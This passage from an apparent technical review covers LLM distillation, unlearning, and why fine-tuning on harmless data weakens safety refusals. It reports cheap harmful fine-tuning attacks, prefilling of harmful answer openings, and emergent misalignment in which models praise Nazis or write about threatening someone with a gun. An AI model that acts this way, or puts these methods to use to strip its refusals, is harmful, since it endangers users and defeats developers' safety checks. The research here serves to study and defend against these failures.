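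The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but did much worse on science, where guessing would score about 25%. It is hard to tell how much of the weak science result comes from the training collection, which had 39 times as many mathematics examples as science ones, and how much comes from the model's size, since 1.5 billion weights leave little room for scientific facts.

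### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Two years earlier, after ChatGPT appeared, several groups had tried a cruder form of distillation. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

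By contrast, the 13B model did worse on factual questions after training. Its score on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts found in Wikipedia, fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more conversations did not raise scores on factual questions, but using a larger base model did.

The crowd workers had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, and the fully trained imitator 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same question did so 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for the imitator. The imitator sounded like an expert even when everything it wrote was wrong, and raters without specialist knowledge often missed the errors.

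Gudibande and colleagues argued that ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than a small set of conversations could pass on, since such a set might be a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. They also warned that imitating a more knowledgeable model could teach a student model to guess. Later experiments found the same problem with fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts.

Narrow imitation worked much better than training on general conversations. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions raised the 13B model's score from 20 to 27. The 7B model's score rose from 17 to 22, whereas training on general conversations had lowered it to 10. The 6,000 examples are unlikely to have contained most of the facts in the test, so much of the gain probably came from learning to answer briefly and directly from knowledge the models already had.

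### What reasoning distillation changed

Models distilled from R1 improved at problem-solving and programming, two of the abilities that imitation had failed to improve in 2023. DeepSeek's dataset had nearly 30 times as many tokens as the largest ChatGPT dataset and mostly covered subjects where a computer can check the answer. It also included R1's reasoning, so the students could learn the procedure as well as the result.

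The amount of data matters less than this comparison suggests. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes datasets that range from 1,000 questions to 3.2 million solutions. s1-32B, trained on the smallest, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. A thousand worked examples can't teach much mathematics to a model that lacks it, so s1-32B must have learned mainly how to use what it already knew.

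*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* tried to separate the effect of learning a reasoning pattern from that of learning new knowledge. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on reasoning text selected to contain no knowledge beyond the model's own. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the model could not solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts at each. The paper concluded that a reasoning pattern makes a student more reliable on problems it can already solve in some attempts, but that it needs new knowledge to solve others. DeepSeek's much larger gain with the same starting model probably came from both the reasoning pattern and new knowledge.

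More recent work suggests the same. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) proposes that training on long chains of thought mainly teaches a model to organise its existing knowledge into steps. An example whose final answer is wrong because of an arithmetic error can still show how to divide up a problem and check the parts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports that distillation also helps reasoning more than recall when it is done late in pretraining rather than afterwards.

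A student can also copy the procedure badly. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) found small students that copied the style of long reasoning, including its pauses and second thoughts, but not the logic, and sometimes repeated themselves or drifted off topic. According to *ReJump* (2025), students picked up their teachers' habit of exploring and checking, along with a tendency to overthink. These traits helped on a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, but they could make a student score lower than its own base model on MATH-500.

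Medicine is a harder case, because each reasoning step depends on facts. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model's reasoning before and after distillation. After distillation, the model chose the right answer more often, but a larger share of its steps contained a factual error. That share rose for every kind of step, and for most kinds it rose by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points. Many of the faulty steps named the right type of disease but overstated a link or wrongly ruled something out. The reasoning got worse even when the model answered correctly both before and after distillation. A hospital that tests a distilled model only on its final answers would miss these errors, and they could mislead a doctor who reads the explanation.

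Knowledge can occasionally pass to a student through text that doesn't contain it. In a study by Mansurov and colleagues, student models gained 3.17 points on GPQA from number sequences written by a teacher that had trained on related questions. In most cases, though, a developer should assume that the student will not learn facts the teacher was never asked about.

### Student size and teacher strength

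The size of the student limits what it can learn, however good the teacher is. Researchers describe the limit for ordinary pretraining with a formula called a scaling law, which predicts a model's average loss on new text:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{c}$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate the other constants from many training runs. As $D$ grows, the term with $B$ shrinks towards zero but the term with $A$ does not change, so a small model levels off at a higher loss than a large one.

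Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out a similar law for logit distillation. Their teachers and students had 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens. A student's loss depended on its own size, the number of tokens it trained on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on that loss, so a small teacher trained for longer could be as useful as a large one.

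A better teacher improves the student only up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the divergence between teacher and student always grew as the teacher improved, until the student could no longer benefit. They attribute the gap not to size alone but to learning capacity, which covers both what the student can represent and how well training can find it. A developer with a very small student may therefore get better results from a mid-sized teacher than from the strongest one available.

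Given enough data and computing power, distillation never produced a lower loss than ordinary training. But it is more efficient when a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and the training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. If a developer needs only one student and would have to train a teacher for it, ordinary training is the better choice.

These experiments trained students from scratch on web text and measured average loss, which can hide a failure to learn rare facts. DeepSeek's students started from pretrained models and learned from written answers. Their scores suggest that size matters more for knowledge than for procedure. The 32B Qwen student scores 28 points higher than the 1.5B student on GPQA and 10 points higher on MATH-500. The gain on MATH-500 may be smaller partly because the 1.5B model had already been specialised in mathematics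 and because MATH-500 scores have little room to rise.

### Memorised text

Large models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem if the passages are private. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher that reproduces its training data also exposes its students to that data. A developer could then train a student that repeats text they never had permission to use.

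Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned a 12B teacher model on a million passages of web text, then trained two 1.4B models on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and the other by logit distillation. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

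The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%, although the student was slightly better at predicting new text. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not, the student had memorised 18. In two other model families, students also memorised far less than ordinary models of the same size.

Borkar and colleagues think the loss explains the difference. Ordinary training pushes the model to give a high probability to the exact next word, even in a passage too complex for it to predict. In logit distillation, a student that can't match the teacher's confidence can spread its probability over several words. The passages that students memorised were mostly simple and repetitive, which made them easy to identify in advance. When the researchers removed all 706 of them and repeated the distillation,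 the new student memorised only four others.

Sequence distillation carried more risk. The overall rate was again 0.07%, but the student inherited 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18. The test made recitation likely because every prompt was the opening of a passage from the teacher's training data. Mathematics questions would probably draw out much less memorised text. However, Borkar and colleagues note that in earlier research on machine translation, students usually inherited what their teachers had memorised, so the low rates may not hold for every task.

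### Knowledge the teacher no longer shows

Unlearning means training a model to stop showing some piece of knowledge. Like other safeguards added after pretraining, it often leaves the knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can recover it. A student that starts with random weights doesn't have this knowledge, and may never learn it if the teacher's outputs don't reveal it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, demonstrated this with small models. They trained a model with 100 million weights on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. With another model, of 300 million weights, they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

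Researchers tested whether a bilingual model trained to behave as if it had never learned Korean would still relearn it quickly. They trained a comparison model on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to match its probabilities until the two behaved almost identically. They did the same with a model that started from random weights. They then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the best result at each point. The bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the model that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model, even though all three had behaved alike before fine-tuning.

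Developers rarely have such a comparison model, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three standard unlearning methods. The most successful method trained the bilingual model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on Korean text. The model's loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 that results from guessing evenly among about 256,000 tokens, while its loss on English hardly changed. In arithmetic, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%.

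They then distilled each unlearned model into a new one with random weights. The students were much harder to retrain on the removed material than their teachers, and in some cases were nearly as resistant as models that had never seen it. Half of the text used for the language distillation was in Korean, but the students did not learn Korean because they were trained to match the teacher's probabilities rather than predict the actual next word, and on Korean text those probabilities contained almost no information. The protection was weaker when the teacher's unlearning was poor, as with one method that left the teacher 7% accurate at multiplication and division.

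Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute. To use less, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise, then repaired it with distillation. More damage gave more protection but required more repair. At its strongest, the method matched the protection of retraining on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

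The results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, a public model from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. The method made relearning harder, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

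In practice, most distillation starts from a pretrained model rather than random weights. All six of DeepSeek's students began as pretrained models, so they are closer to the bilingual model in the first experiment. Such a student could learn to imitate a teacher that shows no knowledge of a dangerous subject and still keep what it learned about that subject in pretraining.

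## Why harmless fine-tuning data weakens refusals

An aligned model can begin to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, such as everyday questions or programming exercises. The size of the effect depends on the data, the training method and chance. In experiments from 2026, models whose refusals had weakened still had clearly different internal states for harmful and harmless requests. The fault therefore probably occurs after the model reads the request and before it starts to answer.

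### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first reported this effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They sent each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance. They then fine-tuned the models for one pass on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly, both sets of general instructions.

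Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. With Dolly, the rate rose to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama. Customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, and the Llama runs followed Meta's recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally raised the rate further. The increase was larger in some categories, including malware, fraud and political campaigning.

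Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of compliance with harmful requests to 88.8%. A filter can catch at least some openly harmful examples, but Alpaca contains none. Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why harmless data weakens refusals, but tested neither. The model might forget its safety training, or training on helpful answers might work against refusing.

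### Which datasets weaken refusals

Cao and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in November 2026, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight aligned models that have 8 to 32 billion weights. Three of their five datasets contain varied requests with answers: Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, a programming version of Alpaca. The other two each contain one narrow kind of task, school mathematics problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA. The researchers trained every version on 1,600 examples and repeated each combination with three seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

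Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 2 of the 288 harmful test requests, or 0.7%. The table gives the percentage it complied with after fine-tuning, for each of the three seeds. The experiment did not include full fine-tuning on the two narrow datasets.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 59.0, 34.4, 47.2 | 73.6, 81.2, 83.0 |
| Dolly | 57.6, 34.0, 44.1 | 68.8, 53.5, 84.4 |
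| Code-Alpaca | 38.2, 42.7, 35.8 | 78.8, 79.9, 77.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | – |
| MedQA | 1.4, 1.0, 1.0 | – |

The other models mostly followed the same pattern. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. In the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. GSM8K and MedQA changed harmful compliance by only a few points, except that GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B.

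How much refusals weaken also depends on chance. After the same training on Code-Alpaca, one version of Qwen3-14B complied with 35.8% of the harmful requests and another with 10.1%. A developer who tests one fine-tuned model and finds its refusals intact can't assume the next run will preserve them.

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did in both models on which Cao and colleagues compared the two methods. But both methods ran for the same number of training steps, and the LoRA runs adapted only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens. The LoRA models may therefore have kept more of their refusals because they learned less overall. The same problem affects comparisons of how much the two methods cause models to forget.

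Fine-tuning on a narrow, harmless task can make a model less safe. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries instead raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on GSM8K maths problems raised it to only 3.3%. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's rate stayed below 3% after training on each of the three tasks.

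Variety is one plausible reason why some datasets weaken refusals more than others. A model trained only on mathematics problems can learn to answer those differently without changing how it responds to other requests, whereas a varied dataset teaches it to answer any request. Variety doesn't explain why training on summaries weakened refusals in one model and not the other.

### Reading harmfulness from internal states

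A model that stops refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but with less effect on its answers. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, so Cao and colleagues used probes to tell them apart. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal states.

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The researchers gave each aligned model 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and trained a probe on the hidden states to tell the two kinds of request apart. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a score, $s$. They then froze the probe and applied it to the fine-tuned versions to test whether the distinction was still readable in the same way. A new probe trained for each version might have found the information even if fine-tuning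 had rearranged it.

They took readings at two tokens. One is the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed the whole of it. The other is the last token of the chat template, which follows the request and marks the start of the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer there. At each place, they measured how far apart the harmful and harmless scores were:

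$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}, \qquad R = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{aligned}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score of a group, $\sigma$ is the spread of scores within the groups, and $R$ is the share of the original separation that remains. If fine-tuning halves the gap between the averages and does not change the spread, $R$ is 0.5.

At the end of the request, $R$ was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the end of the chat template, the median $R$ was 0.87 in versions that kept their refusals and 0.38 in versions with weakened refusals. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while the harmless requests had not moved.

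The more harmful compliance rose, the less separation remained at the end of the template. Across all the versions, the Spearman correlation between the two was −0.87, where −1 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. Individual requests showed the same relationship. On a scale where the aligned model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the score for the request about robbing a bank fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, and the model answered it. After training on GSM8K, the request scored 1.01 and the model refused it.

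The score indicates a tendency and has no fixed cut-off. In the same Alpaca version, the score for a request for tools that collect email addresses fell to 0.01, and the model answered. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell to 0.30, but the model still declined.

In LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, $R$ at the end of the template also fell early. Its median was 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final value of 0.45. Harmful compliance had risen only 9 points by then, compared with 22 by the end.

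### Information the model may not use

A probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's answer. Cao and colleagues trained another probe to tell long requests from short ones, and it worked well on the aligned models, although length presumably has little to do with refusal. So the fact that a probe can still detect harmfulness at the end of the request after fine-tuning doesn't prove that harmfulness still affects what the model writes.

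It also does not show that safety training caused a lasting change there. Cao and colleagues cite work in which base models already carried this information before any safety training. A model has to represent the subject of a request to answer it, and the subject often reveals that the request is harmful.

The near-perfect scores are also partly due to how the probe was tested. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probe may have picked up differences in style. On requests from other collections, the probe was less accurate even for aligned models. In versions with weakened refusals, the median $R$ at the end of these requests was 0.84, still well above the 0.46 at the end of the template.

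The probe at the end of the template seems to measure the model's inclination to refuse, so it correlates strongly with harmful compliance partly because both measure refusal. It flagged 97% to 99% of unfamiliar harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, which aligned models often refuse. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6% of these harmless requests.

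Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. Fine-tuning also disturbs the end of the template in general, since the length probe lost some of its separation there too. But other work suggests that the template tokens have a special role in safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn into the middle of answers and found that harmful and harmless content was much easier to separate at these tokens than at the last token of the answer so far.

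### The path from recognising harm to refusing

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, propose that safety training mainly builds a path from the recognition of harm to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this path. To locate it, they used Fisher information, which measures how much a small change to the weights would change a model's behaviour. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the change in the model's behaviour on harmful requests is approximately

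$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

$F$ is a matrix built from gradients, which measure how much each weight affects the probability of an answer. A step of length $a$ in one direction changes the behaviour by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda a^2$, where $\lambda$ is the sensitivity in that direction. For example, a step of 0.1 changes the behaviour by 0.04 when $\lambda$ is 8, but by only 0.0004 when $\lambda$ is 0.08.

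Guo and colleagues found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity of refusals, a pattern known as low-rank structure. On average, the most sensitive direction held 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. In the second-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. A weight change that happens to point in one of these directions can damage refusals badly while doing little damage to anything else.

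They then took a model with extra safety training and fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. In the last layer, the highest sensitivity, meaning how much a small step in the worst direction would disturb the responses, rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only about 1.2-fold for science answers.

The sharpening could be a result of the damage rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues calculated the sensitivity from a fixed set of refusals. The gradients for a refusal are small when the model gives it a high probability, and they grow as that probability falls. A model that had lost its refusals for any reason would therefore tend to show higher sensitivity.

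Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful compliance from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training on 256 examples beforehand reduced harmful compliance to zero, but the same fine-tuning then raised it to 85.7%. With about 10,000 safety examples, it rose from zero to 59.6%.

Harsh training settings probably explain part of this. The model that reached 85.7% also dropped from 66.5% to 52.5% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, it scored 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But refusals can also weaken a great deal with little loss of general knowledge. LoRA raised the same model's harmful compliance to 24.5% after 100 examples and 58.8% after 5,000, while its MMLU score stayed within 2 points of the original.

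To test cause and effect, Guo and colleagues copied hidden states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the point where it produces the first word of its answer. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones, but a high figure is unsurprising because the model converts that state almost directly into word probabilities. Copying an earlier layer's state restored less. This result is more informative, because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's late layers make it more likely to answer even when they receive a state from the aligned model.

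Cao and colleagues found that the change begins before the last layer. In versions with weakened refusals, the separation began to diverge from that in the other versions 30% to 69% of the way through the network, depending on the model. In 66 of the 84 versions with weakened refusals, training had changed only the attention matrices, not the MLP blocks where Guo and colleagues measured the sharpening. Both studies find the damage just before the answer starts, but changes to the last MLP can't be the only way to cause it.

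### How few examples bring refusals back

Lost refusals are easy to restore by retraining the model on a few examples of refusing. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten such examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General test scores mostly held steady or rose, although two models lost more than 10 points on a set of yes-or-no questions.

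Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, so most of that information must already have been in the model. But the general tests used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which may not show whether the model has also started refusing harmless requests.

Some refusals returned without retraining. Guo and colleagues started each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" and let the model continue. Harmful compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000. They took this as a sign that the models' internal representation of harm had survived.

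A model's refusal after its answer is made to begin "I apologize, but I cannot" is weak evidence about its safety training, because the same opening works on models that never had any. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that the base model Llama-2-7B complied with 68.6% of harmful requests, but with only 2.1% when its answers began with those words. People who open this way seldom go on to help, and a base model can learn this pattern from ordinary text.

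### Whether the model forgets

The model seems to keep the distinction between harmful and harmless requests after fine-tuning but stop acting on it, which fits spurious forgetting. If fine-tuning erased the distinction, the frozen probes would fail at the end of the request, and ten examples would not be enough for a repair. The very low MMLU scores after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples suggest that harsher training also causes more general forgetting.

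The other early suggestion was that training on helpful answers works against refusing. This fits the weaker refusals seen after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, which answer every request, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning on GSM8K and MedQA, which also answer every question, usually did no harm.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, looked for forgetting in the movement of the weights. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. The difference between each copy and the original gave them a danger direction and a safety direction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights had moved in each direction at every step $t$:

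$$p(t) = (\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot \hat{V}$$

$\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_t$ for the weights at step $t$, and $\hat{V}$ for the direction, scaled to length 1.

The weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. If fine-tuning simply reversed the safety training, they should have moved backwards along the safety direction. The loss of safety also lagged behind the movement. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while $p(t)$ rose from 0 to 6, then dropped below 1 after the movement slowed. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety withstands some drift and then fails quickly.

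However, the two directions also came from different training methods. The danger direction, like the Dolly model, came from supervised fine-tuning, while the safety direction came from training on pairs of better and worse answers. Any supervised fine-tuning might therefore move the weights somewhat in the danger direction, even if its data had no effect on safety.

### Outlier examples

A few unusual examples could cause most of the damage. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) introduced a method for finding harmless examples that break safety. One version of the method calculates how each example would change the weights and compares that change with the one openly harmful examples would cause. An example about cookery or arithmetic can score highly if it would push the weights in a similar direction. If this explanation is right, the gradients of these outliers conflict with the safety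 training, and removing the outliers from the data should protect refusals.

Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. In the model with 256 safety examples, fine-tuning on these raised harmful compliance to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples. In the model with 10,000 safety examples, the figures were 54.6% and 63.4%. A second way of selecting low-conflict examples also did better than random selection in the first model, but did worse in the second, where compliance reached 70.6%. Careful selection can reduce the damage, but the models still complied with more than half of the harmful requests when the outliers were excluded.

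Individual examples differ in their effect on refusals. Wang and colleagues score each one by how far a training step on it would move the weights in the danger direction compared with the safety direction. These scores place every example on a scale of risk, which fits the results better than dividing the dataset into a few bad examples and a safe remainder.

### The opening words of an answer

The damage is just before the first token, which fits Qi and colleagues' 2024 proposal that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first word to zero and changes nothing after it. The model then looks perfectly safe, but if anything makes it produce that word, the rest follows as it would have before training. Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved somewhat like this. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a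 harmful answer, it produced harmful content for 42.1% of the requests.

Harmless data could disturb these opening tokens by accident. Aligned models learn to assign a very high probability to starting ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" A training example that goes straight to a summary has an opening the model rates as unlikely, so training on it greatly changes the probabilities of the opening tokens. Refusals begin at the same position, so this change may weaken them too.

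The timing supports this account. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful compliance reached 22.1% after ten steps of training on summaries and only 25.5% after more than 600. With training on database queries, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. Most of the increase therefore came while the model was learning the new way to open an answer.

Qi and colleagues also tried limiting how far the model's token probabilities could move during training, with a strong limit on the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest. After training on summaries, harmful compliance was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without a limit. But a weak limit on every token worked almost as well, at 3.9%. These runs also began with smaller training steps, which helped by themselves. The experiment therefore shows that gentler training protects refusals, but not that the first five tokens need special protection. The stronger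 limit on those tokens did matter when the training data was openly harmful. Harmful compliance was 86.2% with the weak limit on every token and 4.6% with the strong limit on the first five.

GSM8K does not fit this explanation well, because its worked solutions also start without a polite phrase, yet fine-tuning on them rarely weakens refusals. Changes to the opening tokens are probably part of the mechanism, but the kind of request before them must also matter.

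How far refusal extends into an answer also depends on how the original developer trained the model. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

### Similarity to harmful requests

Fine-tuning data may do more damage when they resemble the model's safety-training data. Wang and colleagues list this among the existing explanations. The explanation is hard to test on released models because makers seldom publish their safety data. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues measured this similarity in their main comparisons, so their results can't show whether it matters. Varied instructions probably resemble safety data more than mathematics problems do, which would fit the pattern in most models but not the damage that GSM8K did to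 OLMo-2-13B.

Safety data consist largely of harmful requests paired with refusals, so similarity to harmful requests is a reasonable substitute for similarity to safety data. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested this measure on three models that accept speech in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. They ranked harmless spoken questions by how close their wording was to harmful requests, then fine-tuned each model on the closest quarter, the farthest quarter or a random quarter. The table shows the percentage of harmful AdvBench requests that the models complied with.

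| Model | Before | Closest quarter | Random quarter | Farthest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 87.1 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 20.2 | 13.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The closest questions weakened refusals most in every model, but by very different amounts. The pattern was less regular with larger samples. A random three-quarters of the questions raised Kimi-Audio's harmful compliance to 32.7%, compared with 16.9% for the closest three-quarters. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, since repeated runs of the same training differed by up to 26 points in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

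A person reading the data might not notice the resemblance. In Qwen2.5-Omni, similar sound weakened refusals more than similar wording did. In one speech-recognition model's internal representation, the question "When was the polio vaccine developed?" was closest to a request for help with hacking.

Roh and colleagues conclude that audio models still detect harm after fine-tuning but stop refusing, while text models lose both abilities. Probe results from Cao and colleagues contradict the claim about text models. The evidence for audio models is indirect. The audio encoder, which converts sound into numbers, stayed frozen during training and so could not change, but this doesn't show whether the language model that receives its output still detects harm.

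Inside the language model, a signal associated with refusal became much weaker in the late layers. This measurement is least reliable for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the researchers defined the signal by comparing 519 requests the model refused with the only one it answered. Instructions could still restore refusals. In one of the most damaged versions of Kimi-Audio, a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests cut its compliance with them from 65.6% to zero.

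## Whether fine-tuning changes a model's values

Fine-tuning can change a model's values as well as its refusals, sometimes on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. Different ways of measuring values often give very different estimates of the size of the change.

### Measuring values

The simplest test is a questionnaire. Many researchers use the World Values Survey, which asks people about subjects such as family, religion and government. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Other tests present dilemmas and infer values from the model's choices. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) used real dilemmas from Reddit and identified 2,288 values behind the options. Researchers can also observe a model carrying out tasks on its own as an agent, but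 *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) describes the values of agents as largely unexplored.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, whose stated and revealed preferences often differ. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that the stated values of six models poorly predicted their actions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between questionnaire answers and choices in realistic scenarios, for people as well as models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that explicit reasoning doesn't close the gap. A developer who changes a model's survey answers therefore can't assume that the model's behaviour has changed too.

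### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

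*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, the code was still insecure, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

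The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each, and compared the results. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one. On a 10-point alignment scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.06 and 4.42 points lower after insecure code than after secure code, while Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 and 1.21 points lower. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, the DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about threatening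 the person with a gun.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment mainly affected answers to harmless questions and hardly changed how their model handled harmful ones. A refusal test could therefore miss this misalignment.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of 13 datasets, including bad advice as well as insecure code. They measured eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, the shift is

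$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

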